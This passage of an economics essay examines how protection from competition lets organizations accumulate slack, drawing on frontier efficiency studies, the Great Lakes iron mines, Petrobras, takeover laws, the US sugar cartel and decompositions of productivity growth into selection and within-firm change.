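The other common method, stochastic frontier analysis, allows for luck. In its simplest form the economist estimates

ln(actual cost) = ln(lowest attainable cost) + v + u

Here v is luck and errors in the data, which can raise or lower cost, and u is inefficiency, which can only raise it. Economists can't observe v and u separately, so they assume that v is symmetrical and u is one-sided, and use the skew in unexplained costs to estimate how much is inefficiency. The efficiency score is e^(−u), so a u of 0.22 gives about 0.8. If luck is skewed too, because fires and lawsuits raise costs more than good luck lowers them, the method will count some bad luck as inefficiency.

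Both methods also count any disadvantage missing from the data as inefficiency. If the third ferry crosses a faster river, it will burn more fuel however well its owner runs it. Old equipment, less skilled workers and better service can also lower a score. The textbook *Stochastic Frontier* gives the example of Svenska Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank with an expense ratio of barely 45 percent, compared with over 70 percent at Credit Suisse and Deutsche Bank. Its managers had worked to cut costs since a crisis nearly destroyed it in the late 1960s, which suggests a real difference in efficiency. But the three banks were not in quite the same business, so the ratio alone can't show whether Handelsbanken was more efficient.

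Estimates of waste can depend heavily on the choice of frontier. Meller, in *Efficiency Frontiers for Industrial Establishments of Different Sizes*, applied an early frontier method to Chile's 1967 manufacturing census and found that about 75 percent of establishments were more than 50 percent below the most efficient in their industry. However, when the best plant sets the standard, one unusually lucky or misreported plant can make all the others look inefficient.

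Frantz (2018), in *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency*, reviewed this literature and put the average score at about 0.8 across more than 200 studies covering many regions and industries. He takes this to mean that the average firm operates about 20 percent below its frontier. Most of the studies he describes are of banks. He also cites Bergsman's 1974 estimate that X-inefficiency costs perhaps 4 percent of national output, which is 40 to 400 times the usual estimates of allocative loss.

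The average should be treated with caution because measured inefficiency depends largely on the technique. Frantz cites Berger and Humphrey's survey of 130 studies of financial institutions, in which the efficiency of US banks averaged 0.72 by methods such as data envelopment analysis and 0.84 by methods such as stochastic frontier analysis, implying inefficiency of 28 or 16 percent. For Spanish banks, Tortosa-Ausina found average efficiency of 0.53 in 1985 and 0.79 in 1995, while de Guevara and Maudos found 0.93 for 1986 to 2002. These differences are too large to be explained entirely by the banks themselves.

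The selection of studies is another problem. Leibenstein, who had published no original empirical work on X-efficiency, asked Frantz for a survey. In *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, Frantz (2012) recalls telling him that about 30 studies had been published by 1984. Frantz counted studies whose authors had called their results consistent with the theory, so his collection would tend to support it. He also acknowledges in his review that the researchers rarely tested the psychological causes Leibenstein proposed. They usually compared scores before and after an increase in pressure and took an improvement as confirmation.

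Many of the firms behind the 0.8 figure had competitors, and firms in competitive industries also differ in how well they perform, so the figure is not an estimate of the waste caused by monopoly. Estimating the effect of a lack of competition requires comparing scores where competition is strong with scores where it is weak, or following the same firms as competition changes.

Frontier methods are least useful for an organization with no peers. The only ferry in the world would get the top efficiency score of 1, because it would be compared only with itself. Dividing the organization into parts helps a little. Okeahalam, whose study Frantz also describes, compared 61 branches of one South African bank and found an average efficiency score of 0.83. Such a comparison can find weak branches, but not a fault that head office imposes on all of them. If every branch got worse at the same rate,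 a new comparison each year would also give the same scores. Detecting that decline requires measuring each year against a frontier from a fixed date, and even then new technology may hide it.

### Why the dispute matters for drift

Even if Stigler was right, outsiders would have little reason to feel reassured. He asked whether anybody benefits from the resources, not whether they serve the organization's purpose, and resources that insiders take for themselves do not serve it. The ferry owner may think her nephew's company is worth his wages, but a county that subsidized the boat to get people across the river would still be paying for a man who does nothing to help with that.

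The kind of waste also affects how it is likely to change. Nobody has a reason to defend a mistake, so an organization may correct it once someone points it out, although it can keep making new ones if it has nothing to compare its performance against. When the waste is somebody's shorter day or easier job, the people who benefit will resist losing it. They may also ask for more as the surplus grows, as the union does in Bridgman's model. If Stigler's account of the waste is correct, there is therefore more reason to expect drift than if the waste came from scattered errors. His account also raises the question of whether insiders who gain in this way change the organization's purpose too.

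## What happens when competitive pressure arrives or is taken away?

A better test than frontier scores is a natural experiment, which follows the same firms through a sudden change in competition that they did not cause. Iron ore mines around the Great Lakes and Brazil's state oil company came under competitive pressure after decades of being safe from it. Pressure fell for American firms covered by new takeover laws and for sugar producers in a government-backed cartel.

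### The iron mines of the Great Lakes

From the 1880s to the end of the 1970s, the mines of Minnesota and its neighbors had no foreign rivals in supplying the steelworks around the lower Great Lakes, because foreign mines were too far away. A ton of iron ore often sold for as little as $10 at the mine, so freight made up a large part of what a steelworks paid.

Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, describes this protection as a ceiling on the local price. Brazil was the only serious potential rival, and its producers already sold ore in Europe. They would send it to Chicago instead only if the higher price there covered the extra freight, so the local mines were safe as long as they charged less than

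ceiling price = Brazilian price in Europe + (freight from Brazil to Chicago − freight from Brazil to Europe)

In 1994, for example, Brazilian ore sold in Europe for $38.03 a ton, including $6.50 for freight. Freight to Chicago cost $24.35, so the ceiling there was $55.88, 47 percent above the European price.

In the late 1970s, Brazilian pellets (ore baked into small balls) would have cost over 20 percent more in Chicago than local ones. Then steel production collapsed in Europe and North America. Between 1982 and 1984, the price Brazilian producers earned in Europe after freight fell by more than a quarter, so they would have accepted a lower price in Chicago too. Their pellets would now have cost over 20 percent less there than local ones. The effect on the Great Lakes mines was much like the sudden removal of a tariff. Their owners mothballed a quarter of the mines in Minnesota and temporarily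 closed the others while they considered shutting them permanently.

Output per hour in Minnesota's pellet mines showed little trend during the 1970s, but by 1987 it was more than double its 1980 level. In Canada, where Schmitz could also measure total factor productivity, it fell to 14 percent below its 1981 level before rising to 48 percent above it by 1989, and the competitive threat from Brazil receded.

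Schmitz found that the usual explanations for such a jump accounted for little of it. Closing weak mines never accounted for more than 7 percent of Minnesota's gain. Investment was at a record low relative to output, so the mines cannot have bought much new technology. In Canada, hours worked fell by 46 percent from 1981 to 1990, and by 43 percent after adjusting for workers' age and education, so the workforce had not become much more skilled. Most of the surviving Minnesota mines produced at least as much in the late 1980s as in 1980, which means they had not simply cut back to their best deposits.

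### Who may change a fuse

The way people worked had changed. Before the crisis, a machine operator could not replace a fuse, a light bulb or a wiper blade on his own machine. He had to stop and wait for the repair staff, who were divided into nearly 30 job classifications. A welder who came to a simple piece of pipefitting had to wait for a pipefitter. Truck drivers changed shifts at a fixed point in the mine, and the trucks stood idle while a van carried the drivers back and forth, which could take half an hour out of an eight-hour shift.

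These rules wasted fuel and machinery as well as labor. The furnaces that bake the pellets run at about 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and operators don't turn them off for short stoppages, so they kept burning fuel while other machines waited for repair. When the rules loosened, output per unit of furnace fuel and of diesel rose sharply, but output per unit of electricity did not, probably because operators could already switch off electrical machines during a stoppage. This pattern makes new technology an unlikely explanation for the gains.

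Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, estimated that it needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators it allowed to look after their own machines. Repair work took up 50 to 55 percent of all hours there before the crisis and about 28 percent afterwards. Schmitz rounds these figures to about 50 and 25 percent in his introduction. Over the same period, total employment halved and output recovered to its old level. So out of every 100 workers before the crisis, roughly 52 did repairs. Afterwards 50 workers remained, of whom about 14 did repairs, so repair staff accounted for about three-quarters of the lost jobs.

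Stigler would have said the workers were taking part of their rent as leisure. Schmitz considers that explanation "vastly incomplete", because workers who wanted rest had no reason to want idle machines and wasted fuel too. The waste is also hard to reconcile with the bargain in Greenwood and Weiss's model of these mines, in which neither side could gain without hurting the other. Schmitz suggests that the groups in the mine may have disagreed over how to divide the savings, or may not have trusted each other to honor a deal. They may also have expected the local towns, which already taxed the mines at about 10 percent of their value, to take the gains.

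It is uncertain how much of the productivity gain came from the rule changes, because many miners changed their habits voluntarily and no contract recorded it. Schmitz told Wirtz (2003, *Mining for Missing Links*) that the share seemed to be "a lot of it" but that an exact number was hard to find. Differences between mines support him. One mine that closed in the 1980s and reopened without a union in 1990 soon quadrupled its 1980 productivity, while the others had at most tripled theirs. The National mine had survived the 1980s with many of its old rules. When new owners bought it under threat of closure in 1993 and made further changes, productivity jumped again, so the first crisis had evidently not removed all the waste.

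Minnesota's pellet mines had never been a single monopoly. There were eight in 1980, most of them owned by rival steel companies. But any newcomer had to dig where the ore was, deal with the same union and pay tax to the same towns. Inland Steel, which opened a mine there in the late 1970s, had essentially the same union contract as the others. A manager who compared his mine with its neighbors would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

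### The mines that stayed safe

*Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity* (Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, 2002) compares iron ore mines in different regions. Steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific, and because ore is so costly to ship, Atlantic mines came under far more pressure. Most Atlantic producers doubled their labor productivity, while Pacific producers gained little. This difference is hard to explain by a new technique spreading through the world's mines, which should have raised productivity everywhere.

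Brazil is an exception. It sells into the Atlantic market, but its costs were so low that the slump hardly threatened its mines, and Wirtz reports no improvement in their productivity. *Threats to Industry Survival and Labor Productivity* (Galdon Sanchez and Schmitz, 2000), an earlier version of the comparison, sorted countries by how likely their mines were to close. Productivity typically rose by 50 to 100 percent where the risk of closure was high and by little or nothing where there was no risk.

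This makes the iron ore case a test of the fear of closure more than of competition. The two arrived together, and falling demand would have put the mines in trouble even without Brazil. Schmitz stresses how unusual the threat was. The American steel industry also suffered badly in the 1980s and adopted far more new technology than the mines did, but its labor productivity rose by 63 percent between 1980 and 1988, compared with 103 percent in iron ore. Nobody doubted that some American steelmaking would survive. The large American railroads faced new competition after deregulation and kept most of their restrictive work rules. So moderate pressure on an organization that expects to survive may achieve much less than the doubling of productivity in iron ore suggests.

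Robe River, an iron ore mine in Australia, became more productive even though it was in no danger of closing. On a single day in July 1986, its new owners replaced the senior managers and abolished the old work rules. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down at times, but within a few months the new managers had won on most points. Output rose by about 75 percent over five years and labor productivity tripled. Other Australian mines did not do the same for many years, although similar gains may have been available to them. This is only one mine, and its new managers wrote much of the account of what happened there, but it shows that determined owners can remove slack that the market would have let them keep.

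### Petrobras and rivals who barely came

Brazil's government created the oil company Petrobras as a state monopoly in 1954 and wrote the monopoly into the constitution in 1988. Congress ended the monopoly with a constitutional amendment in 1995, and a 1997 law opened the industry to any firm. Brazil privatized many state firms in those years, including its largest iron ore producer, but kept Petrobras.

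*Sustainable Miracles* (Bridgman, Gomes and Teixeira, 2005) estimated Petrobras's total factor productivity from its production, workforce, capital and number of wells (a proxy for materials). Productivity fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, made no lasting gain until 1993, and then rose by 82 percent between 1994 and 2000. Petrobras still had 98 percent of refining capacity in 2003, and although other firms bought some exploration rights, they found little oil, so the possibility of competition alone seems to have been enough to raise productivity.

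The figures for shorter periods complicate that story.

| Period | Growth of labor productivity, percent a year | Growth of total factor productivity, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1980 | −6.4 | −11.6 |
| 1981–1985 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| 1986–1993 | 2.0 | −2.8 |
| 1994–2000 | 11.8 | 8.6 |

Petrobras's total factor productivity grew almost as fast in 1981–1985, when the company was a secure monopoly, as it did after the reform, so something other than a threat of entry can evidently produce such rapid growth. One possible cause is the delay between investing in an oil field and getting oil from it. Petrobras's capital grew quickly until 1993 and hardly at all afterwards. If oil from the earlier investment arrived after 1994, measured productivity would be too low before the reform and too high after it.

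The date of the reform is also uncertain. Bridgman and colleagues choose 1994, before the amendment, which is reasonable because managers react to expected changes. But they say President Cardoso took office in January 1994, and he actually took office a year later. Brazil also introduced a new currency in 1994 that ended years of extreme inflation. This could have affected both how a large company was run and the accounts used to estimate its capital.

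It is also unclear what the managers feared. The 2005 paper says there were no plans to privatize Petrobras and attributes the productivity gain to the threat of competition alone. The later version, *Threatening to increase productivity* (2010), attributes it to the threats of competition and privatization together. The gain was large, but the case that possible rivals caused it is much weaker than the case for the effect of pressure on the iron mines.

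### When managers become harder to remove

Managers may also fear losing their jobs in a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys control of a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws that made such takeovers harder. For three to five years after buying a large stake, the buyer could not merge with the company or sell its assets to repay the debt behind the purchase, unless the board had agreed beforehand. The laws weakened the threat of a takeover without reducing competition for customers. In Alchian and Kessel's argument, that threat was what disciplined monopolies.

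*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) measured the effect by comparing factories in the same state whose owners were incorporated in different states. An American company answers to the takeover law of the state where it is incorporated, which is often not where its factories are. For example, two factories may stand in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. Both have the same local economy, but Delaware's 1988 takeover law protected only the first company's managers. A change at the first factory that did not occur at the second was therefore probably due to the law. The paper applied this comparison across a sample with more than 220,000 yearly observations of factories.

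After the laws passed, production workers' wages rose by about 1 percent and white-collar wages by about 4 percent relative to unprotected firms. Companies closed fewer old factories but opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change, although some economists had predicted that managers would use their freedom to expand. Total factor productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1 percent. The managers seem to have avoided difficult decisions and kept peace with their employees by paying them more, much as Hicks supposed a monopolist would.

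Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, tested whether the effect of laws protecting firms from takeovers depended on how much competition the firms faced. The laws had no significant effect in competitive industries. In uncompetitive industries, performance dropped significantly, and wages, overheads and input costs all rose. Apparently either competition for customers or the threat of a takeover could keep managers fairly careful, and slack grew when both were weak.

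The design is good, but it has weaknesses. Companies facing a takeover sometimes lobbied for these laws, and Greyhound executives nearly wrote Arizona's. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant change in wages in the year before a law passed, which makes it less likely that the laws were a response to existing trends. They also knew each company's state of incorporation only for 1995, though a check of 200 firms found just three that had changed states. More seriously, the laws may not have done much to stop takeovers. One study they cite found that takeover attempts rose 48 percent less in states with such laws, while another found little evidence of any effect.

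The changes were also small compared with those in the iron mines. That is not surprising, since protected managers still answered to boards and shareholders, and most still had competitors.

### Forty years of the sugar cartel

During the Depression, the American government allowed many industries to form cartels. Most lasted only a few years, but the sugar cartel survived from 1934 to 1974. The government decided whether new firms could enter, set sales quotas for existing firms, and limited imports. It had rejected the industry's first plan because the plan did too little for farmers. The second plan gave each existing farmer a fixed allotment of land for growing sugar crops and a subsidy paid for by a tax on finished sugar.

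Bridgman, Qi and Schmitz (2009), in *The Economic Performance of Cartels*, tracked how much white sugar factories got from each 2,000-pound ton of beets. This yield depends on how much sugar the beets contain and how much of it the factory can extract. The American average fell 23 percent, from about 310 pounds in 1934 to about 240 by 1974. Beet quality had been improving before the cartel, and the yield rose steadily after the cartel ended.

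Bridgman and colleagues trace the decline to the cartel's rules. The subsidy paid farmers for the sugar in the beet, whether or not a factory could extract it. Farmers who wanted to grow more sugar could not plant more land, so they added water and fertilizer. This produces a greater weight of beets, but they contain a smaller proportion of sugar and are more expensive to process. The higher price of sugar also encouraged this practice, because it made water, fertilizer and processing cheap by comparison. Ignorance can't explain the result, since the Department of Agriculture described in 1939 how late watering and heavy manuring harmed beet quality.

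To test the explanation, Bridgman and colleagues compared regions. Farmers who irrigate have far more control over their beets than farmers who depend on rain, so if the explanation was right, the rules would have done more damage in irrigated areas. Before the cartel, the amount of sugar factories got from each ton of beets was rising at about the same rate in both kinds of area. Under the cartel, it fell substantially in irrigated areas but kept rising in the others. In California, where farmers irrigated most of the land, beets had been 18 percent sugar when the national average was 16 percent, but by the end of the 1960s they were below average.

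Since the rain-fed factories belonged to the same cartel, protection alone cannot have caused the decline. The industry's history supports this too. *Does regulation reduce productivity?*, an earlier version of the study, notes that American sugar producers have had protection from foreign rivals for nearly 150 years but were under these regulations for only 40. However, sugar per ton of beets is an incomplete measure of efficiency, because a farmer with cheap water may sensibly accept beets with less sugar in exchange for a larger crop.

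The cartel also fixed where sugar was grown, which did more harm over time. *Cartels Destroy Productivity* (Bridgman, Qi and Schmitz, 2015) reports that the allotments did little harm in 1934, when marginal farms in different regions were about equally profitable. After the Second World War, land and water in California and Colorado became much more valuable for other uses, so production should have moved toward Minnesota and North Dakota. It could not, because farmers were not allowed to sell their allotments or rent them outside their own county. The subsidy also kept some farmers planting at a loss. A farmer who lost $1 on a ton of beets but received a $2 subsidy would keep growing them, even though the land would have been worth more under another crop.

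By the mid-1960s, the loss from such planting was at least 25 percent of value added in beet sugar and 42 percent in cane sugar. In beet farming, it consumed essentially all of the cartel's profit. The members still didn't reform the rules, because some regions benefited greatly from them and asking Congress for better ones would have given critics a chance to attack the cartel.

### A lower level or a continuing decline?

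Suppose that every year an organization's performance receives a random push, up or down, of typical size 1. If something corrects a tenth of any accumulated change each year, performance follows

xₜ = 0.9 × xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where x is the distance from the starting level and e is the year's push. The correction could come from an owner, a regulator or customers who leave. Among many such organizations, the spread (the standard deviation) grows at first and then levels off. It stops growing when the variance V satisfies V = 0.81 × V + 1, so V = 1 / 0.19 and the spread is about 2.3. If nothing corrects the changes, the variances simply add up, and after 100 years the spread is √100 = 10.

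Random changes make organizations differ more from one another without making them worse on average. Suppose growing slack adds a steady decline of half a unit a year.

| Years since protection began | Spread, 10 percent corrected each year | Spread, no correction | Average decline, 10 percent corrected each year | Average decline, no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
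| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 10 | 5.0 | 50 |

Performance keeps falling if nothing corrects it. With correction, it falls for a couple of decades and then settles about 5 units down, where the yearly correction equals the yearly push. After ten years, the two averages differ by less than the spread in either case, so a ten-year record of one organization is too short to tell which process is at work, though forty years would usually be enough.

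On balance, the natural experiments fit productivity settling at a lower level better than they fit an endless decline. By 1970 the mines had been safe from competition for almost a century, and their productivity stayed roughly flat over the next decade, as one would expect of organizations that had already settled. The mines later doubled output per hour with much the same equipment, so in 1980 they were working at perhaps half of what was possible. If that gap had opened evenly since the late 1950s, when companies first developed Minnesota's pellet industry, productivity would have fallen by nearly 3 percent a year relative to its potential, or about a quarter over the 1970s. That should have been visible unless better technology offset it. But if the gap had opened evenly over a whole century, the fall in the 1970s would have been only 7 percent, which ordinary swings in production could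 easily have hidden, so the flat decade is evidence only against rapid drift.

The work rules accumulated slowly. Wirtz describes how steel industry managers, influenced by the engineer Frederick Taylor, introduced narrow repair jobs around 1900, and how unions opposed these jobs at first but came to defend them over decades of bargaining. So there may well have been a long period of drift before the flat one, but nobody has the figures to show it.

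The evidence from Petrobras is mixed. Its labor productivity doubled relative to that of the American oil industry between 1980 and 1985, then kept pace with it until 1993. But its total factor productivity fell by about a fifth between 1985 and 1993, which could reflect drift or the delay between investing and producing oil. In the takeover study, wages at protected firms were 1.5 percent higher a year after a law passed and 1.9 percent higher from the second year on. The difference between those figures is well within the margin of error, and the second figure is an average over all the later years.

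A merger of Norway's cement makers looks more like slow correction. The firms had a cartel that based each one's share of home sales on its past production, so they overproduced and sold the surplus abroad below cost. In 1968 they merged into a monopoly, which had no obvious reason to keep exporting at a loss. Bridgman and colleagues, citing a study by Röller and Steen, report that exports first doubled, took nearly ten years to return to their earlier level, and did not stop until 1986.

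Sugar is the clearest case of drift and has the longest record. The loss built up over 40 years without anyone deciding on it. This could happen without people getting lazier, because the rules stayed fixed while the prices of sugar, land and water changed, and every farmer responded sensibly to the payments on offer. An organization whose rules are hard to revise may therefore keep getting worse even if the people in it work as hard as ever.

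Even the favorable evidence comes from organizations whose waste had some outer limit. Brazilian ore set a ceiling on the mines' costs, just as the bridge limited the ferry owner's fare. Any industry whose efficiency kept declining would eventually have reached such a limit and lost its protection, so the industries that stayed protected long enough to study are disproportionately those that had stopped declining. We can learn little from them about an organization whose customers have no alternative at any price.

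## Does competition weed out weak firms or improve the ones that survive?

When the Great Lakes iron mines doubled their productivity, closures of weak mines accounted for very little of the gain. But in some industries, most of the improvement comes from new businesses replacing old ones. An organization without rivals would lack both the pressure to improve and this replacement. Perhaps its owners could apply the pressure themselves, but replacement is much harder to reproduce inside a single organization.

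### Splitting a change into its parts

An industry's average productivity, in which large firms count for more than small ones, can rise in four ways. Firms may improve, better firms may grow at the expense of worse ones, newcomers may be better than average, or the firms that close may be worse than average. An equation that George Price worked out for evolutionary biology in 1970 separates change within firms from shifts between them:

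change in the average = Cov(g, z) + E(g × Δz)

Here z is a firm's score at the start, Δz is the change in that score, and g is the firm's growth relative to the industry's. A firm whose share of the industry rises by a fifth has a g of 1.2. The selection term, Cov(g, z), is positive when firms with higher scores grow faster. The within-organization term, E(g × Δz), is the average change inside firms, with each firm weighted by its new size.

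Suppose two firms of equal size score 10 and 6, so the average is 8. Over a year, the first grows by 20 percent and the second shrinks by 20 percent, which leaves them with 60 and 40 percent of the industry. If neither changed internally, the average would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, so selection adds 0.4. But each firm also loses 0.5 through growing slack, so the average falls by 0.1, to 7.9. A single organization that declined at the same rate would fall by the full 0.5, because there would be no selection to offset the decline.

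A firm that closes has a g of 0. A newcomer has no score at the start, so economists add a separate term for entry. If a newcomer scoring 9 took a tenth of this industry, the average would rise from 7.9 to 8.01. The industry would then have improved slightly over the year, even though both original firms declined.

Holm (2014) explained in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* that the method most economists use for such decompositions is a slight generalization of Price's equation. It adds a term for firms that improve and grow at the same time. For example, if the first firm improves by 1 and the second doesn't change, the improvement is worth 0.5 at the first firm's old share of the industry and 0.6 at its new share. Price's equation counts the extra 0.1 as change within firms, while the usual method reports it separately.

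A decomposition shows where an improvement occurred but not whether competition caused it, so change within firms is not the same as the pressure effect. One firm may improve by buying a better machine that it would have bought even without rivals. Another may improve because it fears closure. The decomposition records both gains as change within the firm, although the threat of selection produced only the second.

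### Why concrete plants do better near other concrete plants

Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so a ready-mixed concrete plant can serve only nearby building sites. The United States therefore has hundreds of local markets for nearly the same product, some with many plants per square mile and others with few. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, used these markets to compare the selection and pressure effects directly. His data were about 7,400 plant observations from the manufacturing censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992, which recorded output in cubic yards. Measuring output by revenue could have made a plant look productive merely because it charged high prices.

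Simply comparing markets could understate the benefits of competition, because an unusually efficient plant may deter rivals. Backus therefore relied on differences in competition that came from local demand, which he measured by building permits and spending on roads. He found that plants with 2.3 times as many others per square mile around them got about 4 percent more concrete from the same inputs. He describes this difference in density, which is one standard deviation, as an increase of about 85 percent, but he measured density in natural logarithms, where a rise of 0.85 means multiplying the original number by 2.3.

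If competition moves customers to better plants, the more productive plants should have larger market shares where there are more rivals. Backus tested this by splitting each market's average productivity into two parts, the unweighted average across its plants and a term that is positive when more productive plants are also bigger. More competition raised the unweighted average but had no detectable effect on the second term.

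The plain average of plant productivity can also rise because weak plants close, and about a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next. To isolate the effect of closures, Backus assumed that owners learn how productive a plant is by operating it and only then decide whether to close it. He could predict part of a plant's productivity in the next period from its productivity in the previous one, and that part reflects which plants survived. The rest was a surprise that came too late to affect the decision. Once he controlled for the predictable part, any remaining effect of competition had to come from changes within plants. That effect was about ten times the effect of closures, which he could not distinguish from zero.

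His third test covered the whole range of plants in each market. The same increase in density raised productivity by about 4.6 percent near the bottom of the range, 3.1 percent just above the middle and 4.8 percent near the top. Closing weak plants would raise the bottom but leave the top where it was. Some weeding out may still have occurred, but it can't explain why the best plants gained so much.

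When Backus combined his estimates, 3.39 percentage points of the 3.98 percent gain came from improvements within plants, 0.34 from closures and 0.25 from shifts of output to better plants. Plants with more competitors were also more specialized and used more management hours per hour of production work. Backus suggests that managers who can observe competitors may find it easier to tell what their own workers are doing, as in the yardstick model.

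The study's main weakness is that it compares different places. When Backus followed the same plants over time, he got a similar estimate, but it was too imprecise to mean much. Plants in dense markets may gain from something other than competition, such as shorter trips to customers. He found no sign of this but could not rule it out. His test for closures also assumes that a plant can't influence its own underlying productivity, for example through research.

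Even if Backus is right about concrete, his result doesn't show that a monopoly would lose little without selection. He compared markets with more and fewer competitors, and the average market had about 14 plants belonging to about 10 firms. Earlier research had found that less productive concrete plants are more likely to close, a form of selection that an organization with no rivals would lose entirely. Backus found only that this selection was not noticeably stronger where competition was more intense.

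Plants also differ widely in productivity, so weeding out the weak ones could raise the average. A concrete plant one standard deviation above the average got about 31 percent more output from its inputs than the average plant, though some of that gap is probably error in the data. The gap is far larger than the 4 percent gain from a one-standard-deviation increase in competition. Roughly three-quarters of a plant's lead remained after a year.

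### Where new businesses do most of the work

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all the growth in labor productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed. One plausible reason is that a store's size, site and layout are hard to change once it is open. But the data tracked individual stores, and a new store counted as an entrant even if an existing chain had opened it. Some of this turnover may therefore have been companies replacing their own stores, which a monopoly could also do.

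Manufacturing looks more like the concrete industry. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) compared industries in France, Germany, Britain and the United States and found that learning within firms contributed more to productivity growth than market selection did. In most of the decompositions Holm reviewed, selection also accounted for a fairly small part of productivity growth.

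However, the results vary with the method and the period. In American manufacturing from 1977 to 1982, selection accounted for 85 percent of the growth in labor productivity when researchers measured each plant's size by hours worked. The same researchers generally found little selection when they measured size by output, studied total factor productivity or looked at ten-year periods. In Canadian manufacturing, selection dominated from 1973 to 1979 but was negligible in the next two periods. Holm suspects that selection looks larger over short periods, and his Danish data for 1992 to 2010 are tentative evidence that it is stronger in recessions, when weak firms find it harder to survive.

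The usual method can also hide selection when workers move between industries. Danish workers were moving from manufacturing, where expensive machinery makes output per worker high, to services, where it is lower. This lowered the national average even if better firms were outcompeting worse ones within each industry. Holm therefore measured selection between industries and selection between firms separately, and found that the usual method had understated selection.

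Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately, and found that survival depended on demand as well as technical efficiency. A wasteful firm can survive because customers like its product or have few alternatives nearby. Young producers also charged lower prices than established ones, so revenue-based measures understate newcomers' productivity, and studies that use them probably underestimate how much entry raises productivity.

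### Concentration and profit margins in Canada

*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Labour Productivity Growth in Canada* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, suggests that the answer also depends on what one means by competition. It covers most Canadian businesses with at least three employees from 2000 to 2019 and measures competition in each industry in three ways. The first is concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. The second is the margin between price and cost, as a share of the price. The third, the Boone indicator, is how sharply profits fall as costs rise. In 2000, a firm with costs 1 percent higher than another's typically had about 10 percent less profit. By 2019 the difference was about 8 percent, which suggests that firms with high costs were under less competitive pressure.

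Concentration affected productivity growth mainly through shifts between firms, while margins and the Boone indicator were related mainly to changes within firms. Average margins rose from 9 to 12 percent of the price over the period. According to the study's estimates, an increase of that size is associated with labor productivity growth that is about 1 percentage point lower in a given firm, and about 1.5 points lower in the most productive tenth of firms. This fits Backus's finding that competition helps the best plants too, and it is a reason to doubt that an organization that starts out ahead can do without competitive pressure.

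The estimates are correlations. An economic boom, for instance, may raise both margins and output per hour. When output per hour falls back the next year, the high margins will seem to have caused the slowdown.

The results for concentration are even weaker evidence about a true monopoly. In the study's fitted curves, productivity growth rises with concentration up to 0.53 for whole industries and 0.12 for individual firms, then falls. For a monopoly, with a concentration of 1, the industry curve gives growth about 4 points higher than in an industry of countless tiny firms, while the firm curve gives growth about 15 points lower. Neither figure is believable, because average concentration in Canada was only 0.05 to 0.07, and the curves are based on little data near 1.

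### What is lost when there is only one organization

Suppose again that the firm scoring 10 grows by 20 percent a year and the firm scoring 6 shrinks by 20 percent a year, but each firm's own score also falls by 0.5 a year. The table compares them with a single organization that starts at their average score of 8 and also loses 0.5 a year.

| Years | Average of the two rivals | Single organization | Advantage from selection |
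|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

The advantage from selection can never exceed 2, because selection stops once the weaker firm has almost disappeared. The survivor then declines just as fast as the single organization, about four years behind it. To stop the decline, the industry needs a supply of newcomers better than the firms already there. Two established firms that nobody can challenge therefore offer much less protection against drift than one might expect from their rivalry.

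The example isolates the effect of selection by assuming that rivalry does not slow a firm's internal decline. In practice, a monopoly would also lose the pressure of competition, so it would probably decline faster internally than either rival.

Pressure on managers can come from sources other than a rival organization. It came from new owners at the Robe River mine, and audits or comparisons with similar organizations elsewhere might also keep managers careful. These substitutes may work badly, but they can act on a single organization. Selection between organizations has no such substitute. An auditor can report that the only organization is failing, but its customers and resources have no better one to move to.

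### Choosing among units, staff and policies

Price's equation also works inside an organization, with divisions in place of firms. It then splits the change within the organization into a selection term, for shifts between divisions, and a term for change within each division. Holm argues that selection generally takes place at several levels at once. He also warns that managers' decisions, rather than competition, cause some of the reallocation between plants in decomposition studies, so companies probably already do some of this selecting themselves.

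If the two firms in the example merged, head office could move a fifth of the weaker division's staff to the stronger one and gain the same 0.4 that the market had provided. It could also copy the better division's methods everywhere, which a market does only slowly. If the copying worked perfectly, the average would rise from 8 to 10 at once. A ferry company with several boats can try a new timetable on one of them, keep it if passengers like it, and promote the captain who suggested it. None of this requires a rival company, but it does require somebody at head office who wants to do it, which the Pakistani textile mills seem to have lacked.

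Internal selection also depends on good measurement. If half of the gap between the two divisions was luck, moving the staff would gain only 0.2. If head office rewards the wrong thing, selection will make the organization better at that, as happened at Wells Fargo.

Selection inside an organization can also do harm. Suppose the weaker division is better at lobbying, and head office moves a fifth of the stronger division's staff to it. The selection term becomes −0.4, which together with the internal loss of 0.5 lowers the average to 7.1 instead of 7.9. The same can happen with staff if managers promote people who agree with them, or with policies if the people who chose a policy also judge whether it worked. A firm with competitors can make these mistakes too, but it will tend to lose customers to firms that don't.

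Faults that all the units share are even harder to remove. Suppose a head office rule lowers both divisions' scores by 1, to 9 and 5. The gap between them is still 4, so moving staff adds 0.4 as before, but it can't recover the point lost to the rule. In an industry with several firms, a firm without the rule would have a 1-point advantage over the others and tend to grow.

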